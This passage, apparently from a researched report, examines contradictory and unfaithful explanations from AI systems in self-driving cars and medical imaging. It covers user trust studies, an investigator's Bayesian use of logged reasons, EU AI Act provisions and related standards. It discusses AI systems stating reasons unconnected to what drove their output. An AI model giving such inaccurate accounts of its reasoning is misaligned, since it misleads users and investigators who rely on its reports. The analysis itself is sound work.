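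This loss of confidence is reasonable if the explanation is faithful, because a car that reports a cyclist may really have misidentified the pedestrian. If the explanation has little connection to the planned path, as in several of the driving models tested earlier, the error is weaker evidence of a driving problem. Passengers can't tell which kind of explanation they are getting.

The participants were young (24 on average), and they gave ratings instead of taking control of anything. The experiment also included no safety operators, the trained staff who supervise test vehicles and might treat a wrong reason as a fault to report.

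Together with the medical experiments, these results suggest that false reasons cause different mistakes depending on whether people can check them. Passengers who could see the road trusted the car too little, while people who couldn't interpret a mole trusted the AI too much. A pair of contradictory explanations could therefore harm one user through too much trust and another through too little.

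### What happens when people notice a contradiction

None of these experiments showed people contradictory explanations of two nearly identical scenes or scans. The closest evidence comes from factual questions, where some explanations contradicted themselves.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults answered eight difficult questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half.

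| Explanation given with a wrong answer | Participants who accepted the answer |
|---|---|
| Consistent | 83.3% |
| Self-contradictory | 69.7% |
| None | About 73% |

The contradiction roughly cancelled out the extra persuasion from having an explanation. But about seven in ten participants still accepted a wrong answer when the evidence against it was on the screen.

Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. The answers to those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. No correct answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept correct answers.

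In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people questioned ChatGPT freely, so its replies could contradict each other. One participant read that Tesla's first car came out in 2008, and later that it was 2006. They noticed the conflict, asked ChatGPT to verify individual facts over three more rounds, and reached the right answer. A radiologist might have time to check an explanation this way, but a driver deciding whether to take the wheel usually doesn't.

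### What a recorded reason is worth to an investigator

After an accident, an investigator may want to use the system's stated reason as evidence of its cause. How much the reason helps depends on how much more likely the system was to state it under one cause than under another:

odds of cause A after reading the reason = odds before × P(reason if A) ÷ P(reason if B)

Suppose an automated car hits a cyclist at dusk without braking, and its log contains the reason "keep speed because the lane is clear". The car may have failed to detect the cyclist, or it may have detected the cyclist but wrongly predicted that they would stay on the shoulder. The investigators begin by treating these two causes as equally likely.

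If the model would write that sentence in 90% of A cases and 10% of B cases, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 90%. The sentence would then be strong evidence for A.

The investigators then rerun the recorded images with slightly different brightness. The car never brakes, but in about half the runs the explanation is that the cyclist is staying on the shoulder. If the wording depends that much on brightness, the sentence in the log might appear in 55% of A cases and 45% of B cases. The probability of A is then only 55%, so the log barely helps them distinguish A from B. In a lawsuit, each side could also choose a run that supported its account.

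The unstable reason might still reflect a real fault. As with the dog in the Husky example, the car may have detected the cyclist in some runs and missed them in others. The investigators could test this by editing the cyclist into the middle of the lane without changing the light. If the car then braked reliably, it could probably detect cyclists at that brightness, and the wrong prediction would become the more likely cause.

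A medical example, also hypothetical, shows how a contradiction can affect the judgment of a doctor's conduct. A patient has two chest X-rays a few minutes apart because they were slightly turned in one. Both images show a small tumour, but the AI reports none on either. It explains that a round shadow in the turned image is a blood vessel, but that the straight image has no round shadows. The hospital keeps only the straight image and its explanation.

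A year later, another doctor finds the tumour. A reviewer who reads the stored explanation would conclude that the AI never detected the shadow, and would ask the developer to improve detection. The discarded explanation suggests that the AI found the shadow but misjudged it, which calls for different training. The discarded explanation would also have drawn the original doctor's attention to the shadow, while the stored one gave no reason to look. The doctor could therefore appear more or less careless depending on which explanation the hospital kept.

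Stated reasons can be useful despite these examples. Investigators also have camera recordings, vehicle speeds and the scans themselves, so they rarely depend on the explanation alone. They can test how stable an explanation is, but only if someone has stored the original input, the model version and the settings. Rerunning the case after a software update would test a different model.

None of the studies discussed here traces an accident or a misdiagnosis to contradictory explanations, and there doesn't seem to be a well-known case of this happening, so the most serious harms remain hypothetical. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, because an investigator who sees only one explanation has nothing to compare it with.

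### What the rules ask for

The main rules require an explanation of a single decision or general information about a system, but they don't clearly require the reasons given in similar cases to be compatible.

Article 13 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires developers of systems that the law classes as high-risk to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe any ability the system has to explain its output, but the article doesn't require a reason for every output. Article 15 is more relevant to contradictory explanations because it requires these systems to perform consistently in accuracy and robustness. A regulator might apply that requirement to explanations, although the article doesn't mention them.

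Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, amended *Article 113* so that these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The second date usually applies to medical imaging software. The Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval law.

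Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). They can ask for the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. They can't use this right to ask whether a similar person would have received a different reason.

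The right also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except those concerning critical infrastructure. Most diagnostic imaging and self-driving cars therefore fall outside it, although the annex includes emergency patient triage. The consolidated *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not postpone Article 86. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how useful the right will be before then.

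Data protection law provides a similar right. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but the court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might.

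Comparing a decision with the one that different data would have produced resembles a counterfactual test, but the court was concerned with changes in the decision rather than in the stated reason. Requiring the company to describe what it actually did is closer to requiring faithfulness than consistency. The ruling also concerns automated decisions, so it would usually not cover a scan on which a doctor makes the final judgment.

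For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that performs poorly in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components. Both mainly address how safely the vehicle behaves. Contradictory explanations could help a manufacturer find a weakness in the vehicle's perception, but neither standard is designed to ensure that explanations agree.

The US Food and Drug Administration and Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices in 2024. The regulators recommend giving users information about a device's purpose, performance and limitations and, where available, the logic behind its output. The principles are not binding, and they don't include a recommendation that manufacturers compare explanations across similar patients.

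A false explanation might still break a duty to inform people accurately, but no rule here clearly requires a manufacturer or hospital to make the comparison that would reveal the contradiction.

### The case for tolerating some inconsistency

Explanations can be useful even if they sometimes contradict each other. Step-by-step reasoning came with better diagnoses in the radiology trial, and written explanations improved lay people's accuracy overall. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses when the AI explained its classifications. Withholding explanations until they never conflict would give up these gains, although extra confidence is only a gain when the diagnosis is right.

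Forcing explanations to agree could also hide real uncertainty. Suppose a pale area on an X-ray has a 55% chance of being fluid and a 45% chance of being collapsed lung tissue. If a model names fluid for one wording of the question and collapsed tissue for another, the contradiction at least shows that the case is close. Training the model to name fluid every time would remove the contradiction but not the 45% chance of error. A better explanation would include both possibilities and make clear that the image doesn't settle which is present.

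However, listing alternatives doesn't guarantee that readers will recognise the uncertainty. Spitzer and colleagues also gave some radiologists a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. Those who saw GPT-4's standard answer followed a wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time. GPT-4 was wrong on just seven cases in the list format and five in the standard one, so differences between those cases could explain part of the gap.

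A system could instead check itself with a second wording and warn the user if its reasons conflict. How useful the warning is depends on how much more often the reasons conflict when the answer is wrong. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and its reasons conflict for 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The user would then get six warnings about wrong answers and eight about right ones.

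If each warning reduced acceptance by about 14 points, as the contradictions did in the Theta experiment, users would reject about 0.8 more wrong answers and 1.1 more right ones. At this level of accuracy, contradictions would have to be more than four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones for the warnings to prevent more mistakes than they caused. Chen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between consistency and accuracy, which suggests that many systems would not reach that ratio.

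The trade-off is different if users respond to a warning by checking the answer instead of rejecting it. A second look at an X-ray takes a few minutes, while a missed tumour can be fatal, so a radiologist might accept eight unnecessary warnings to catch six errors. A driver has less time to check, and changed explanations in the fog tests were least informative when the images were worst. In either setting, the absence of a warning would be weak evidence that the answer is correct, because a model that ignores the image can give the same reason every time.
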